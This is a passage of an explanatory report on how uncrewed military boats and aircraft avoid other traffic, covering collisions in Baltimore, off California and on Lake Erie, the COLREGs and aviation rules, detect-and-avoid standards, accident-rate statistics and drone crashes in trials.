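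With the avoidance software disabled, only the observers could keep the GARC away from other traffic. There can be good reasons to switch off such software, for instance to measure how an engine holds up without constant detours, but the observers then have to keep a closer watch. The Coast Guard, which published its findings in January 2026, found that the team in Baltimore had instead shrunk from three people to two, that the observers were distracted, and that nobody had given notice of the test at the site.

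Having a smaller team matters more on a long test. If one crew has to cover all 72 hours with one person watching at a time, three people would each watch for a total of 24 hours, and two people for 36. Observers also have little time to react. A boat travelling at 20 knots covers 200 metres in about 19 seconds. In that time, the observer has to notice the danger, judge it and send a command, and the boat has to slow down or turn.

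The rower was badly placed to help avoid a collision. Rowers sit facing backwards, and a scull is low, narrow and quiet. Warning the local clubs would have taken little effort and might have kept the scull off that stretch of river or made its rower look round more often.

The maker had claimed that the GARC complied with Rules 13 to 17 of the COLREGs, the core rules on which of two vessels gives way and how. The Coast Guard found that this claim was not based on any standard. Without agreed encounters, pass marks and sensor conditions, a maker can decide for itself what compliance means, much as the Delft researchers chose their own threshold for a head-on meeting.

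Even a well-tested claim would have left gaps. Rules 14 and 15 apply only between two power-driven vessels, so neither tells a motor boat what to do when it meets a scull bow to bow or crosses its path. Rule 18 ranks fishing and sailing vessels above power-driven ones but does not mention rowing boats. Much therefore depends on ordinary seamanship under Rule 2. The claim also omitted Rule 5, the duty to keep a look-out, and a boat that has not detected a scull cannot apply any steering rule to it. (American inland rules govern the Patapsco, but they follow the COLREGs closely on these points.)

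The accident is good evidence about how a test team can fail. Whether the GARC's avoidance software would have recognised the scull remains unknown.

### Three failures off California

In 2025 the US Navy tested drone boats off California, some of them controlled by software from firms that had not built the boats. Three incidents became public, mostly through press reports that relied on unnamed sources, so their causes are less certain than those in Baltimore.

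In the first incident, in May, more than a dozen boats failed during an exercise. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the failures were linked to control software from the defence company Anduril, and that sailors had warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. When so many boats fail in one exercise, a shared cause, such as software or a radio link, is more likely than a dozen separate engine faults. Anduril replied that such problems are normal in weapons development and do not reveal basic flaws in its technology.

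In June a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea, the GARC's manufacturer, when the drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the towboat and throwing its captain into the water. Rescuers picked him up, and he declined medical treatment. An operator had sent a mistaken command, which could do harm only because the drone boat responded to a command to go ahead while under tow. An engine lock during towing, or a screen that clearly marked the boat as under tow, might have prevented the accident.

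The July accident involved boats from two rival makers, BlackSea and Saronic. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software problem, the other hit it on the starboard side, rode up over its deck and fell back into the water. Reuters, which obtained video of the collision, cited a person with direct knowledge who attributed this accident and the June one to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the separate autonomy software.

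| Incident | Software | Interface | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, boats fail as a group | Probable, given how many failed together | Possible, if the boats and the control program exchanged commands badly | No specific error reported |
| June, towboat capsizes | Reported as contributing | The boat accepted a command to accelerate while under tow | An operator sent the wrong command |
| July, two boats collide | One boat stalled after a software fault | Reported breakdown between onboard systems and outside software | Human error reported, without details |

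The interface column deserves the most attention. Each program may work as its makers intended while the combination fails, for example if one program treats silence as "hold position" and the other as "carry on". Testing each product separately would not reveal this. Armed forces that buy boats from one company and autonomy from another create many such interfaces, and no single supplier is clearly responsible for them.

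The July collision also shows that stopping, a common safety response to a fault, can endanger other boats by leaving an obstacle in their way. If the moving boat had been a fishing vessel, its skipper would have had to work out that the drone was dead in the water, a condition that vessels normally signal with lights or shapes. It is unclear whether the moving drone was running avoidance software. If it wasn't, the collision provides as little evidence about that software as the Baltimore accident.

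The boatbuilders did not explain the causes to Reuters. L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats, said it stood behind the safety and capability of its product. The Pentagon unit that had bought the software had by then paused a nearly $20 million contract with the company, without explaining why.

The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone on Drone Boat Collision Off California* reports, citing Reuters, that these setbacks led Pentagon leaders to question the Navy office in charge of uncrewed ships. The office's head lost his post in May, before the June and July accidents, so they could not have been the reason. The magazine also notes that people regularly cause collisions, and that collisions involving uncrewed vessels attract extra attention.

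### A research boat that nobody saw

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent American accident investigator, published its findings on the Lake Erie collision on 27 October 2026. The uncrewed boat was a SeaTrac SP-48, just under 16 feet long and shaped like a surfboard. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and ocean research agency, was using it to collect water samples off Monroe, Michigan.

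The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* describes how a 45-foot motor yacht travelling at about 20 knots struck the SP-48 at about 7.12 in the evening, an hour before sunset. The SP-48's hull rose a foot above the water, among waves three feet high. The yacht heeled over, throwing the skipper to the deck, and the wreck fouled one of the yacht's propellers. The skipper, who had minor injuries, stopped the engines. The yacht needed about $100,000 of repairs, and the SP-48, worth about $186,000, was a total loss.

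The skipper had six decades of boating experience and had taken several safety courses. His yacht's radar and chart plotter were off, and the yacht was not using AIS, which would have shown him the SP-48's position. All of this was legal for a boat of that size. Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, adds that the radar mast was folded down and that the skipper was not monitoring the marine radio. Even if the radar had been on, it might not have shown him the SP-48, because a fibreglass hull returns only a weak echo. Schuler (2026), in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*, reports that the SP-48 also had no means of sounding a warning.

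The NTSB concluded that the boat's "visual, electronic, and auditory perceptibility were inadequate" for an area that pleasure boats frequent. Whether a boat is perceptible enough depends on the local traffic, because an AIS signal protects it among merchant ships that watch for the signal but does much less among yachts whose skippers have no receiver switched on. The NTSB therefore recommended that NOAA test whether the operators of the vessels usually found in an area can detect its boats.

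CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for safety incidents, describes a similar accident near a wind farm in *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*. A boat carrying wind-farm workers was reportedly steaming into the sun's reflection when its crew failed to see a low-lying uncrewed boat and sank it. The crewed boat reached port but needed significant repairs. The report is brief and anonymous, but it suggests that the Lake Erie collision was not an isolated accident.

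### How supervision lapses

The skipper's failure to see the SP-48 only partly explains the accident, because a pilot on shore was supposed to be supervising the boat. He was working from home, and the boat's navigation cameras and video recording were off. The boat was in "adapted hold". Boating Industry's *NTSB Calls for Stronger Safety Standards for Uncrewed Surface Vessels* (2026) explains that in this mode the boat automatically returned to set waypoints if it drifted more than 150 feet away. The software could not assess nearby traffic or decide to move out of the way.

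An attentive pilot could probably have prevented the collision. At 20 knots, the yacht took three minutes to cover the last nautical mile. A craft with a top speed of 3 knots can move about 280 metres in that time, far enough to leave the yacht's path. But the pilot would have needed a working camera, or some other way to detect a yacht that was not broadcasting its position. A radio call would not have helped, because the skipper was not listening.

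Engineers classify supervision by how closely a person is involved. With a human in the loop, the machine waits for a person's approval before acting. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without approval or supervision. These terms can be unclear about what a particular mode does. The Lake Erie pilot may have looked like a backup to an automatic system, but the system did not avoid traffic, so he was the only lookout. The NTSB recommended that NOAA match its monitoring to each boat's mode, location and actual autonomy.

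Baltimore's observers were in much the same position. In both cases, someone was nominally watching a boat running in a mode that needed their full attention. Staying attentive is harder when nothing happens for long stretches, because the supervisor learns that looking away has no consequences.

Even a well-motivated operator cannot watch several boats at once. If one operator watches four boats in turn for 15 seconds each, every boat goes unwatched for 45 seconds at a time. A boat at 20 knots travels about 460 metres in that time. Alarms can call the operator back sooner, but only for objects that the sensors have detected.

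Supervisors can also cause accidents, as in the June capsizing. A remote operator doesn't feel a towline tighten or hear people shouting from the next boat. Letting a supervisor override the software therefore helps only if the controls show the boat's real condition and make it hard to send dangerous commands by accident.

### Attack boats and the value of being seen

A taller or brighter hull, a flag, lights, a radar reflector, an AIS transmitter and a horn could all help prevent a collision like the one on Lake Erie, but each would also help an enemy find an attack boat. Designers of attack boats want a low hull and a weak radar echo, the same features that made the SP-48 dangerous to the yacht.

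The traffic rules normally provide two chances to avoid a collision, because either crew can act. Suppose each side fails to act in one encounter out of 100, and the failures are unrelated. Both then fail in one out of 10,000. If the other crew cannot see an autonomous boat, only that boat's own sensors and software can prevent a collision, and the figure rises to one in 100. Real failures are often related, since fog or glare can blind both sides, which makes the increase smaller, but losing the second chance still raises the risk.

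A low, dark boat that is hard to see cannot rely on being the stand-on vessel, the one required to hold its course, because holding course helps only if the other crew knows the boat is there. It would be sensible to program such a boat to act as if nobody has seen it and to start avoiding other vessels while they are still far away. This requires good sensors and open water, and the boat may have neither as it approaches an enemy harbour.

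Speed further reduces the time available to avoid a collision. The armed boat in the fishing ground had about 17 seconds to deal with a drifting skiff detected at 300 metres. It would have less than 11 seconds if it detected a motor yacht at the same distance, coming straight towards it at 20 knots. The explosive charge makes any mistake worse, and a rescue crew might not know that the wreck is armed.

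An armed force could keep a boat's lights, AIS and horn on while it crosses civilian waters and switch them off only near the target, in an area with little other traffic. A crewed escort could accompany the boat for the first part of the trip. Commanders may reject these measures in wartime because they reveal the route. A boat with a low hull would also still be harder to see than a taller one.

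Rule 1 gives military craft some latitude. A government can decide that a specially built vessel cannot fully comply with the requirements on the number, position or range of its lights, or on its sound equipment, but the vessel must still comply as closely as possible. This allows for a hull with no room for a normal mast, but does not permit a vessel to run without lights for convenience.

### The favourable record and the crewed baseline

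The US Navy has recorded 183 encounters governed by the COLREGs while operating its uncrewed vessels. These are more relevant to traffic avoidance than the Baltimore collision because each one tested whether the vessel followed the rules. The more often people stepped in, the less the encounters count in favour of the software. If a safety crew corrected the course in a dozen of them, the record would still list those dozen as safe passages, even though the crew had made them safe.

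The Corsair's rescue of the helicopter crew off Oman in June 2026 is a different kind of favourable evidence, because the boat's engines, steering and communications had to work reliably at close quarters. But people were guiding the boat, and a single rescue is little evidence of how it behaves in traffic.

In its own trial on the Great Lakes, the Coast Guard deployed six 33-foot Saildrone Voyagers between April and November 2026. The boats are wind-powered and carry radar, AIS and a camera. Marine Link's *Coast Guard Wraps Up Seasonal Great Lakes USV Evaluation* (2026) reports that human pilots in several control centres steered every boat around the clock. This is much stronger supervision than the SP-48 had, with one pilot at home and the cameras off. The article doesn't give the number of encounters or collisions, so it doesn't show how well the arrangement worked.

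Crewed warships also collide, so they set a lower standard for autonomous boats than one might expect. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. The ships were crossing and the destroyer was required to give way, but its bridge team failed to take early and substantial action. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman collided with a merchant ship near Port Said in Egypt. Nobody was hurt, but the Navy removed the captain. Both warships had large crews and equipment that no small drone boat can match.

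In August 2022 the Coast Guard cutter Winslow Griesser, with a crew of 21, struck a small open boat about four miles off Puerto Rico and killed one person. The NTSB found that neither vessel had kept a proper look-out, according to Marine Link's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* (2023). This smaller case resembles the drone accidents more closely and shows that people on board can fail in the same way as a remote pilot.

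Investigators had no electronic record of what happened on the cutter's bridge. NTSB's *Inadequate Lookout Leads to Collision Between Coast Guard Cutter and Small Boat* recommended that the Coast Guard fit data recorders to its cutters, and urged owners of small boats to install radar reflectors or AIS. Accidents involving uncrewed boats could be easier to investigate, because these boats already carry cameras and computers that can log every command, but the SP-48's operators had left the recording off.

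### Why nobody can compute an accident rate

We cannot tell whether uncrewed boats collide more often than crewed ones. Doing so would require dividing the number of accidents by a measure of exposure, such as hours under way or encounters with other vessels, and neither number is available.

The count of accidents is incomplete. The Baltimore and Lake Erie collisions became public because civilians were involved, and those in California because insiders talked to reporters. Harmless collisions on closed ranges may never become public. It is also unclear which events should count. The SP-48 was holding its position when a yacht hit it, while two drone boats colliding on a test range endangered mainly the Navy's property.

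Exposure is even harder to establish, because the risk per hour varies between trials. A remotely piloted sailing drone in the middle of Lake Huron faces far less risk in an hour than an attack boat travelling at 35 knots near a harbour. Testers also seek out difficult conditions, so a good test programme may record more accidents per hour than an overly cautious one.

The Navy's 183 encounters are too few to show that collisions would be rare, even if none ended in a collision or required anyone to intervene, and all were independent and typical of normal traffic. If the true chance of collision per encounter is p, the chance of seeing no collisions is (1 − p)¹⁸³, which falls below 5 per cent only when p exceeds about 1.6 per cent. The record would therefore still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with one collision in about 60 encounters. A ferry with that collision rate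 that met ten vessels a day would average about one collision a week.

To show with 95% confidence that the risk of collision is below one in 10,000 encounters, the Navy would need about 30,000 encounters without a collision, and more if even one occurred. A useful record would list hours under way in each control mode, encounters within a set distance, near misses and every human intervention. The Navy would also need comparable figures for crewed ships to judge whether autonomous boats are safer.

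### What officials have done, and for which boats

American regulators have known about the gap for years. According to the NTSB, as quoted by Swanson, the Coast Guard drafted one policy document on autonomous vessels in September 2020 and had another in draft since July 2021. Neither had been published when the NTSB released its report in October 2026.

On 1 June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard issued a narrower document, *Oversight of Unmanned, Autonomous and Remote-Control Operations* (2026). It tells captains of the port, the officers responsible for safety in a port area, how to evaluate uncrewed boats. Owners should give advance notice and be ready to describe the boat, its route, sensors and control modes, the training of its operators, and what it does when communications fail. An officer who finds the risk unclear can restrict the operation. The instruction is guidance and creates no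 binding requirements of its own, but the officers' existing powers and the navigation rules still apply.

Owners are also expected to explain how the boat and its operator will comply with the COLREGs, especially the rules on look-out, manoeuvring and lights. This is better than no explanation, but it does not fill the gap that the Baltimore findings exposed, because the Coast Guard has no technical standard against which to test the owner's claims. According to the instruction, no specific rules on autonomous technology exist for vessels that the Coast Guard does not inspect.

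Operators still don't always tell port authorities about their trials. In July 2026 the Coast Guard issued an alert (reprinted in Professional Mariner's *Safety alert*) after finding several uncrewed operations in and near the approaches to major West Coast ports that nobody had coordinated with the captains of the port. A captain of the port who doesn't know about a trial cannot warn other vessels or keep them away, which puts people such as the rower in Baltimore at risk.

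In its October report, the NTSB made two recommendations to the Coast Guard, three to NOAA and one to SeaTrac. It has no power to enforce them. It asked the Coast Guard to develop national standards for visibility, collision avoidance and navigational safety, and to write them into regulations. It asked NOAA to make its boats visible, test whether others can detect them, and monitor them properly. It asked SeaTrac to make the SP-48 easier to see.

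The International Maritime Organization's voluntary code for autonomous ships has covered cargo ships on international voyages since 1 July 2026. The Coast Guard notes that the code does not directly apply to the uncrewed craft its own instruction covers.

| Measure | Legal force | Does it reach a boat that the military owns and operates? |
|---|---|---|
| COLREGs | Binding | Yes, with limited allowances for the lights and sound equipment of specially built craft |
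| Coast Guard findings on Baltimore, January 2026 | None | They concern a military type of boat but impose no duty on its users |
| Coast Guard oversight instruction, June 2026 | Guidance | No, it excludes public vessels |
| Coast Guard alert, July 2026 | Advice | Probably not, if it has the same scope as the instruction |
| NTSB recommendations, October 2026 | None | Only if the Coast Guard writes standards that cover public vessels |
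| International code for autonomous ships | Voluntary | No, it covers cargo ships |

The June instruction excludes much of the traffic that has caused concern. It exempts public vessels, which are essentially those that a government owns or has fully taken over under charter and does not use commercially. Most military boats fit that description. Following a law that Congress passed for the 2026 budget year, the instruction also exempts NOAA's uncrewed research craft up to 35 feet long. A boat like the SP-48 would normally fall within that exemption. The Coast Guard can still intervene if one of NOAA's boats poses an immediate danger.

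Oversight can therefore depend more on who owns a boat than on how dangerous it is. While a manufacturer still owns the drone boat it is testing, the captain of the port can use the instruction to ask for its plans and restrict the trial. Once the Navy takes delivery, the instruction no longer covers the boat, and rowers depend on the Navy's own precautions and the COLREGs.

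## How uncrewed military aircraft keep clear of other air traffic

Military ownership affects which traffic rules apply even more in the air than on the water. A navy's boats must follow the COLREGs, with small allowances, but the main treaty on civil aviation leaves the regulation of military aircraft almost entirely to the states that fly them. Civil pilots avoid each other using traffic rules, radio and eyesight. An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board to look out, so engineers have had to build a substitute for the pilot's eyesight, and regulators have had to quantify judgements they used to leave to pilots.

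### Right of way, eyesight and radio

The right-of-way rules for aircraft resemble those for ships. Two aircraft meeting head-on must both turn right. When two aircraft cross paths, the one that has the other on its right must give way, and an overtaking aircraft must keep clear. Powered aeroplanes give way to gliders, and gliders to balloons, because less manoeuvrable aircraft have priority. Under American rules, a pilot who gives way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft unless "well clear" of it, but for decades nobody defined "well clear" in feet or seconds.

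"See and avoid" is every pilot's duty to watch for other aircraft whenever the weather allows and to stay out of their way. Its importance varies with the airspace. Crassidis explains in *Drone Use Is About to Soar as FAA Scraps Line-of-Sight Rule* that air traffic controllers guide planes through controlled airspace, which includes the areas around airports, above cities and along air routes. In uncontrolled airspace, typically over the countryside, pilots navigate and avoid collisions by themselves.

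Controllers and pilots also rely on transponders, radios that answer a radar signal with the aircraft's identity and altitude. Many aircraft now also carry Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B), which transmits the aircraft's satellite position, altitude and speed at least once a second. Radar updates a position only every 5 to 12 seconds, according to *Transforming Aviation* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. An aircraft flying at 250 knots travels between 640 metres and 1.5 kilometres between updates.

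### Due regard and reserved airspace

The Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation, applies only to civil aircraft. Article 3 classes military, customs and police aircraft as state aircraft. Its only traffic requirement is that governments have "due regard" for the safety of civil aircraft when they write rules for state aircraft. It sets no minimum distance and requires no equipment. In American usage, a commander who flies "due regard" takes over responsibility from controllers for keeping the aircraft away from all others, normally using clear weather, an onboard radar or contact with a radar station.

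This arrangement is demanding but workable for a crewed fighter. A small attack drone may have no radar, no contact with a controller and no pilot who can look around, and the treaty does not define what due regard means in that case. Article 8 requires states to control pilotless aircraft so as to "obviate danger to civil aircraft", but a government could argue that Article 3 exempts its military drones from that duty too. Article 89 also preserves the freedom of action of states affected by war, and most armed drones fly in wartime. An airliner remains a civilian object under the law of war, but that law mainly covers attacks and offers little guidance on air traffic.

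Military aircraft can also be harder for others to detect. GAO notes that a 2018 law bars the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, from requiring ADS-B transmitters on some military aircraft, such as fighters and bombers. The FAA can also let aircraft on sensitive government missions stop broadcasting. In January 2025 a crewed Army helicopter that was not broadcasting by ADS-B collided with an airliner near Washington, killing all 67 people on board both aircraft. Congress has since restricted training flights by military helicopters that do not actively warn nearby airliners. The restriction covers only crewed helicopters, and the armed services can waive it.

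For most of their history, uncrewed military aircraft have kept clear of other traffic by flying in segregated airspace, which authorities reserve for them while sending other traffic elsewhere. This is a strong safeguard because it works even if the drone can't detect other aircraft. It fails when a crewed aircraft enters by mistake or when a drone leaves, for instance after an enemy has jammed its navigation. It also takes airspace away from everyone else. In the early hours of 10 September 2025, about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland. Polish authorities had no way to make the drones avoid airliners, so they temporarily closed four airports, including Warsaw's largest.

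### Detect and avoid, step by step

Detect and avoid systems use sensors and software, in place of a pilot's eyes, to keep an uncrewed aircraft clear of others. They have to find the other aircraft, estimate its track, decide whether the two will come too close, and manoeuvre if so.

Engineers divide methods of detecting other aircraft into cooperative ones, which depend on the other aircraft's transmissions, and non-cooperative ones, which do not. The table draws mainly on GAO's interviews with manufacturers, operators and researchers.

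| Method | What it finds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B receiver | Aircraft that broadcast their position, often several miles away | Misses silent aircraft, and hills block signals at low altitude |
| Camera | Any aircraft in view | Cloud, darkness and glare |
| Microphones | Engines and propellers | Work best in quiet, remote places |
| Ground radar | Aircraft near the station, broadcasting or not | The drone must stay within the radar's coverage |
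| Radar on the drone | Aircraft within its field of view, broadcasting or not | Weight and power consumption |

The software then combines successive measurements into a track with a position, direction and speed, which takes time, as it does at sea. It also has to determine whether the object is really an aircraft, since a flock of birds or a reflection from the ground can look like one for a second or two.

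To decide what is too close, the software needs a definition of "well clear". RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aircraft electronics, put one into its detect-and-avoid standard, DO-365. According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA releases TSOs for detect and avoid and air-to-air radar systems*, the FAA based new equipment orders on the edition known as DO-365C Change 1, with effect from 26 February 2026. Away from airports, and when the other aircraft has a working transponder, the drone is no longer well clear once three conditions hold at the same time:

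- the two aircraft are within 450 feet of each other vertically
- on their present courses they will pass within 4,000 feet of each other horizontally
- the "modified tau", a cautious estimate of the time left, is 35 seconds or less

Modified tau is τ = (r² − D²) / (r × c), where r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft, c is the speed at which that distance is shrinking and D is 4,000 feet. Without D, the formula would be distance divided by closing speed, which is misleading when two aircraft fly almost side by side and drift together slowly. The result can be several minutes even though one turn would make them collide. Subtracting D² makes the time reach zero while the aircraft are still 4,000 feet apart.

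For aircraft without transponders, the standard uses a smaller volume, which McDonough's *DO-366 Appendix-C&D Update with Consideration for New A2 RDR Values* gives as 2,200 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically. A radar light enough for a smaller drone cannot detect aircraft far enough away to protect the larger volume. The smaller volume makes the requirement achievable but leaves a smaller margin against the aircraft that are hardest to detect.

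To avoid another aircraft, the drone makes a gentle turn that follows the right-of-way rules if there is time, or climbs, dives or turns hard if a collision is imminent. In many systems a remote pilot sees the warning and chooses the manoeuvre, while others carry it out automatically. Relying on a remote pilot adds delay, because the warning and the command must each travel over a radio link.

Serres, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *RTCA Detect and Avoid Phase 2*, simulated this chain at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. They modelled the sensors, pilot, avoidance software and radio link in large sets of encounters between aircraft. One measure was the risk ratio, the number of near-collisions with the system divided by the number without it. A ratio of 0.1 would mean that the system prevents nine out of ten near-collisions. They concluded that the detect-and-avoid function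 can tolerate a three-second interruption in the control link. The aircraft in the final runs had equipment that only just met the standard, so the result is more cautious than one based on the best equipment. The simulations did not include an enemy jamming the link for ten minutes.

### A head-on encounter at 500 knots

Suppose a drone and a light jet approach each other head-on at the same altitude, each flying at 250 knots. They close at 500 knots, or 257 metres a second. If the drone first detects the jet at 3 kilometres, they will collide 11.7 seconds later.

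A human pilot would probably react too late to avoid a collision. According to the FAA's long-standing advice on collision avoidance, it takes 12.5 seconds from when a pilot first sees an object to when the aircraft responds. The pilot needs about one second to recognise the object as an aircraft, five to realise that it is on a collision course, four to decide which way to turn and less than half a second to move the controls. The aircraft then takes two seconds to respond.

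Software can speed up recognising and deciding, which take up most of that time, but the aircraft still needs time to turn. If the drone starts an ordinary turn of 3 degrees a second at the moment of detection, it will miss the jet by about 450 metres. If it starts four seconds later, the default delay in the simulations by Serres and colleagues, it will miss by about 200 metres. If the link is also interrupted for three seconds, the distance falls to about 70 metres, well within the 500 feet (about 150 metres) that American engineers treat as a near mid-air collision. An interruption that is tolerable on average can therefore be very dangerous in an encounter that begins late.

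None of these turns would keep the drone well clear. At 3 kilometres, modified tau is already below 10 seconds. It fell below the 35-second limit when the aircraft were 9.2 kilometres apart, so the drone's sensors must detect the other aircraft from further away than that to leave any time for a turn. An ADS-B receiver can often do so, but a small camera usually can't detect an approaching jet at that range because the jet is narrow when seen from the front.

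This is a hard case. A propeller drone at 100 knots that meets a light aeroplane at 120 knots would have 26 seconds from the same distance, which could give a good automatic system time to avoid a collision. A fast attack drone near an air route has less time to react.

### Silent aircraft, false tracks and swarms

Gliders, balloons, crop dusters and some helicopters may legally fly without ADS-B in much of the airspace below the airliners, and a drone that carries only an ADS-B receiver cannot detect them. Pilots' groups told GAO that drones would be safest with an ADS-B receiver plus a second way to detect aircraft that does not depend on transmissions. Others pointed out that the extra equipment adds weight, which creates other safety problems.

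Weight is an even greater obstacle for small munitions. A loitering munition that one soldier can carry weighs only a few kilograms, and its designers want to use that weight for battery and explosive. The existing standards first covered large drones in transit to high altitude, and later expanded to busier airspace and airports. A third phase, for smaller aircraft that fly slowly and close to the ground, was still in progress when RTCA's *Terms of Reference* (2026) appeared in March. The next edition of the main standard, which RTCA planned for December 2026, will mainly add a class of equipment for air taxis and similar aircraft.

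The crew of the other aircraft is a poor backup when the drone is small. American pilots reported 319 drone sightings from January to March 2026 but took avoiding action in only eight, according to *Drone nearly hits United plane landing in Newark, pilot says* (Tsui, Mendoza and Hammond, 2026). Some of the other 311 drones were probably far away, but a pilot may also see a drone too late to avoid it. In June, a United Airlines pilot landing at Newark described a round object about three feet wide passing roughly 100 feet below his aircraft. None of these reports identifies a military drone or shows how the objects were controlled, so they are evidence here only of how late an airline crew may notice something small.

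A more sensitive system also produces more false tracks, because it reacts to things that are not aircraft. A needless turn can put the drone in the path of a real aircraft. If a person has to approve each manoeuvre, that person also learns to wait before responding after a series of false alarms. Raising the detection threshold avoids this, but the drone then takes longer to confirm a real aircraft. In the head-on example, the two aircraft get 257 metres closer with each second of delay.

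Drones in a swarm also have to avoid one another. A hundred drones form 4,950 pairs, and a turn that resolves one conflict can create several others. The detect-and-avoid specification from ASTM (2025), an international standards body, includes a measure of how well drones avoid collisions with each other, but leaves the required level of safety to future work. The drones also cannot simply broadcast their positions by ADS-B. The FAA generally prohibits small drones from transmitting on the system, partly because so many of them could saturate its frequencies and hide crewed aircraft.

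Armed forces also turn their transponders off in war to avoid giving away their positions. With a cheap receiver, an attack drone can still listen for civil ADS-B signals without revealing itself, which would protect most airliners. But ADS-B has no encryption, so an enemy can imitate the signals and could use fake aircraft to push the drone off its route. Its programmers may respond by making it ignore suspicious signals, and it may then ignore a real aeroplane. Because the drone transmits nothing, it also removes the other crew's chance to avoid a collision, as a low, dark boat does at sea. If the other aircraft were a glider with no transmitter, neither side would have any electronic warning.

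### A collision in Afghanistan

On 15 August 2011, an RQ-7 Shadow, an unarmed US Army reconnaissance drone, collided with an Air Force C-130 transport over Afghanistan. The drone struck the left wing between the two engines, according to Aviation Safety Network, an air accident database that relied on unofficial sources for this case. The transport landed safely.

The drone does not appear to have caused the collision. *c130 and rq 7 collision fingers pointing at c130 crew* (sUAS News, 2011) reports Army officials' claim that the Shadow was circling where air traffic control had sent it when the C-130 flew through its holding pattern. The officials had an interest in clearing their own aircraft, but the investigation's finding, published in *Hercules did run down RQ-7B in Afghanistan* (sUAS News, 2013), broadly supports them. The investigation found that the transport overtook the drone after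 departing from procedure, and also faulted the management of the airspace and the controller's inexperience. The full report is not easily available, so this account of the finding relies on a short extract.

On this account, the accident was a failure of people and procedures, not of autonomous software. The Shadow could not detect a large aircraft approaching from behind. The overtaking aircraft had to keep clear, but a drone with a working detect-and-avoid system might have moved out of the way anyway. The controller, the procedures and the assigned position were all forms of segregation, and they gave no protection once the C-130 was in the wrong place.

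### A drone that missed a Cessna

Fourteen years later, a test of detect and avoid nearly caused a collision. The V-BAT, built by the American company Shield AI, is an uncrewed military aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. In July 2025, two Shield AI employees flew a Cessna near a V-BAT to test its new ability to detect and avoid other aircraft. Reuters, citing two people with knowledge of the incident, reported that the V-BAT failed to detect the Cessna and that the Cessna's crew had to steer away. The young son of one of the employees was also on board.

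This is close to a direct failure of the first step, detection, although it is not public which sensor the drone was using, whether the Cessna was broadcasting its position or who was flying the drone. Tests are meant to find such failures, and one miss does not show how often the system fails. The way the company ran the test is more worrying. A child should not be on a flight whose safety may depend on an unproven system or a quick escape. The Cessna's crew were the last safeguard, and they could act because they knew where the drone was, which a passing pilot would not have known.

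A former product manager has also alleged that Shield AI told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it, and that the company altered data in its accident reports. Shield AI denies the claims have merit but has declined to discuss the litigation in detail. If the allegation about the Greek flight is true, a buyer would have credited the software with a pilot's skill. Independent access to the control logs could quickly settle whether a person was flying the aircraft.

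### Crashes in trials

Several other uncrewed military aircraft have crashed in recent trials and exercises, but most of the crashes are not evidence of how well the aircraft avoid traffic. Two of the cases below come from Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes*. The last involves a prototype of the US Air Force's uncrewed fighters, and the cause given is from the manufacturer's own statement, General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026).

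| Aircraft | What happened | Reported cause | Control mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost X, a small helicopter-like reconnaissance drone | Spun and crash-landed near soldiers at an exercise in Germany, January 2025 | Rotor problem, since fixed, according to its maker Anduril | Not reported |
| Altius, a winged drone that can carry munitions | Two crashed in US Air Force tests in Florida, November 2025 | None published | Not reported |
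| V-BAT | More than 50 of about 200 in the maker's own fleet destroyed in 18 months of testing and training | No breakdown published | Not reported for each crash |
| YFQ-42A, an uncrewed fighter | Crashed shortly after take-off in California, 6 April 2026 | Autopilot miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity | Probably under autopilot, given the cause |

The YFQ-42A accident is the only case in the table with a published software cause. An autopilot uses a model of how the aircraft will respond to work out how far to move the controls. If the model has the wrong weight or balance, the nose may rise or fall much more than intended. Such an error could also spoil an avoidance manoeuvre that the software had chosen correctly. The YFQ-42A prototype was a total loss, but nobody was hurt. General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) places the take-off at a company-owned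 airport in the desert, where a crash endangers few people. The company corrected the software, reviewed the accident with the Air Force and resumed flights on or shortly before 21 May.

The Ghost X crash was mechanical if Anduril's account is right. The two Altius crashes may have been mechanical too, since a jammed control surface or a failed motor could send a drone into a dive. Anduril's reputation for autonomous systems is not enough reason to blame autonomy. One Altius fell 8,000 feet, through altitudes that light aircraft use, and no collision-avoidance software could have steered it away from other aircraft because it was no longer under control. Only the reserved airspace of a test range protects other traffic from such a fall.

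Anduril defends its drone crashes as a normal part of development, as it did the boat failures off California. It calls them isolated examples among hundreds of tests and says the Altius has flown more than 2,000 hours. Shield AI claims 18,000 flight hours for the V-BAT since 2019 and reports only 10 mishaps among its customers since early 2025. This defence has some merit, because a company that crashes prototypes on empty land may learn things that prevent deaths later. But losing about a quarter of a fleet is a lot even for a test programme, and one crash in Texas started a grass fire that burned more than 40 acres. Shield AI's flight hours do not give a useful accident rate, because they go back to 2019, while the 50 losses are of upgraded aircraft over 18 months.

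### Civil progress, and what weapons can borrow

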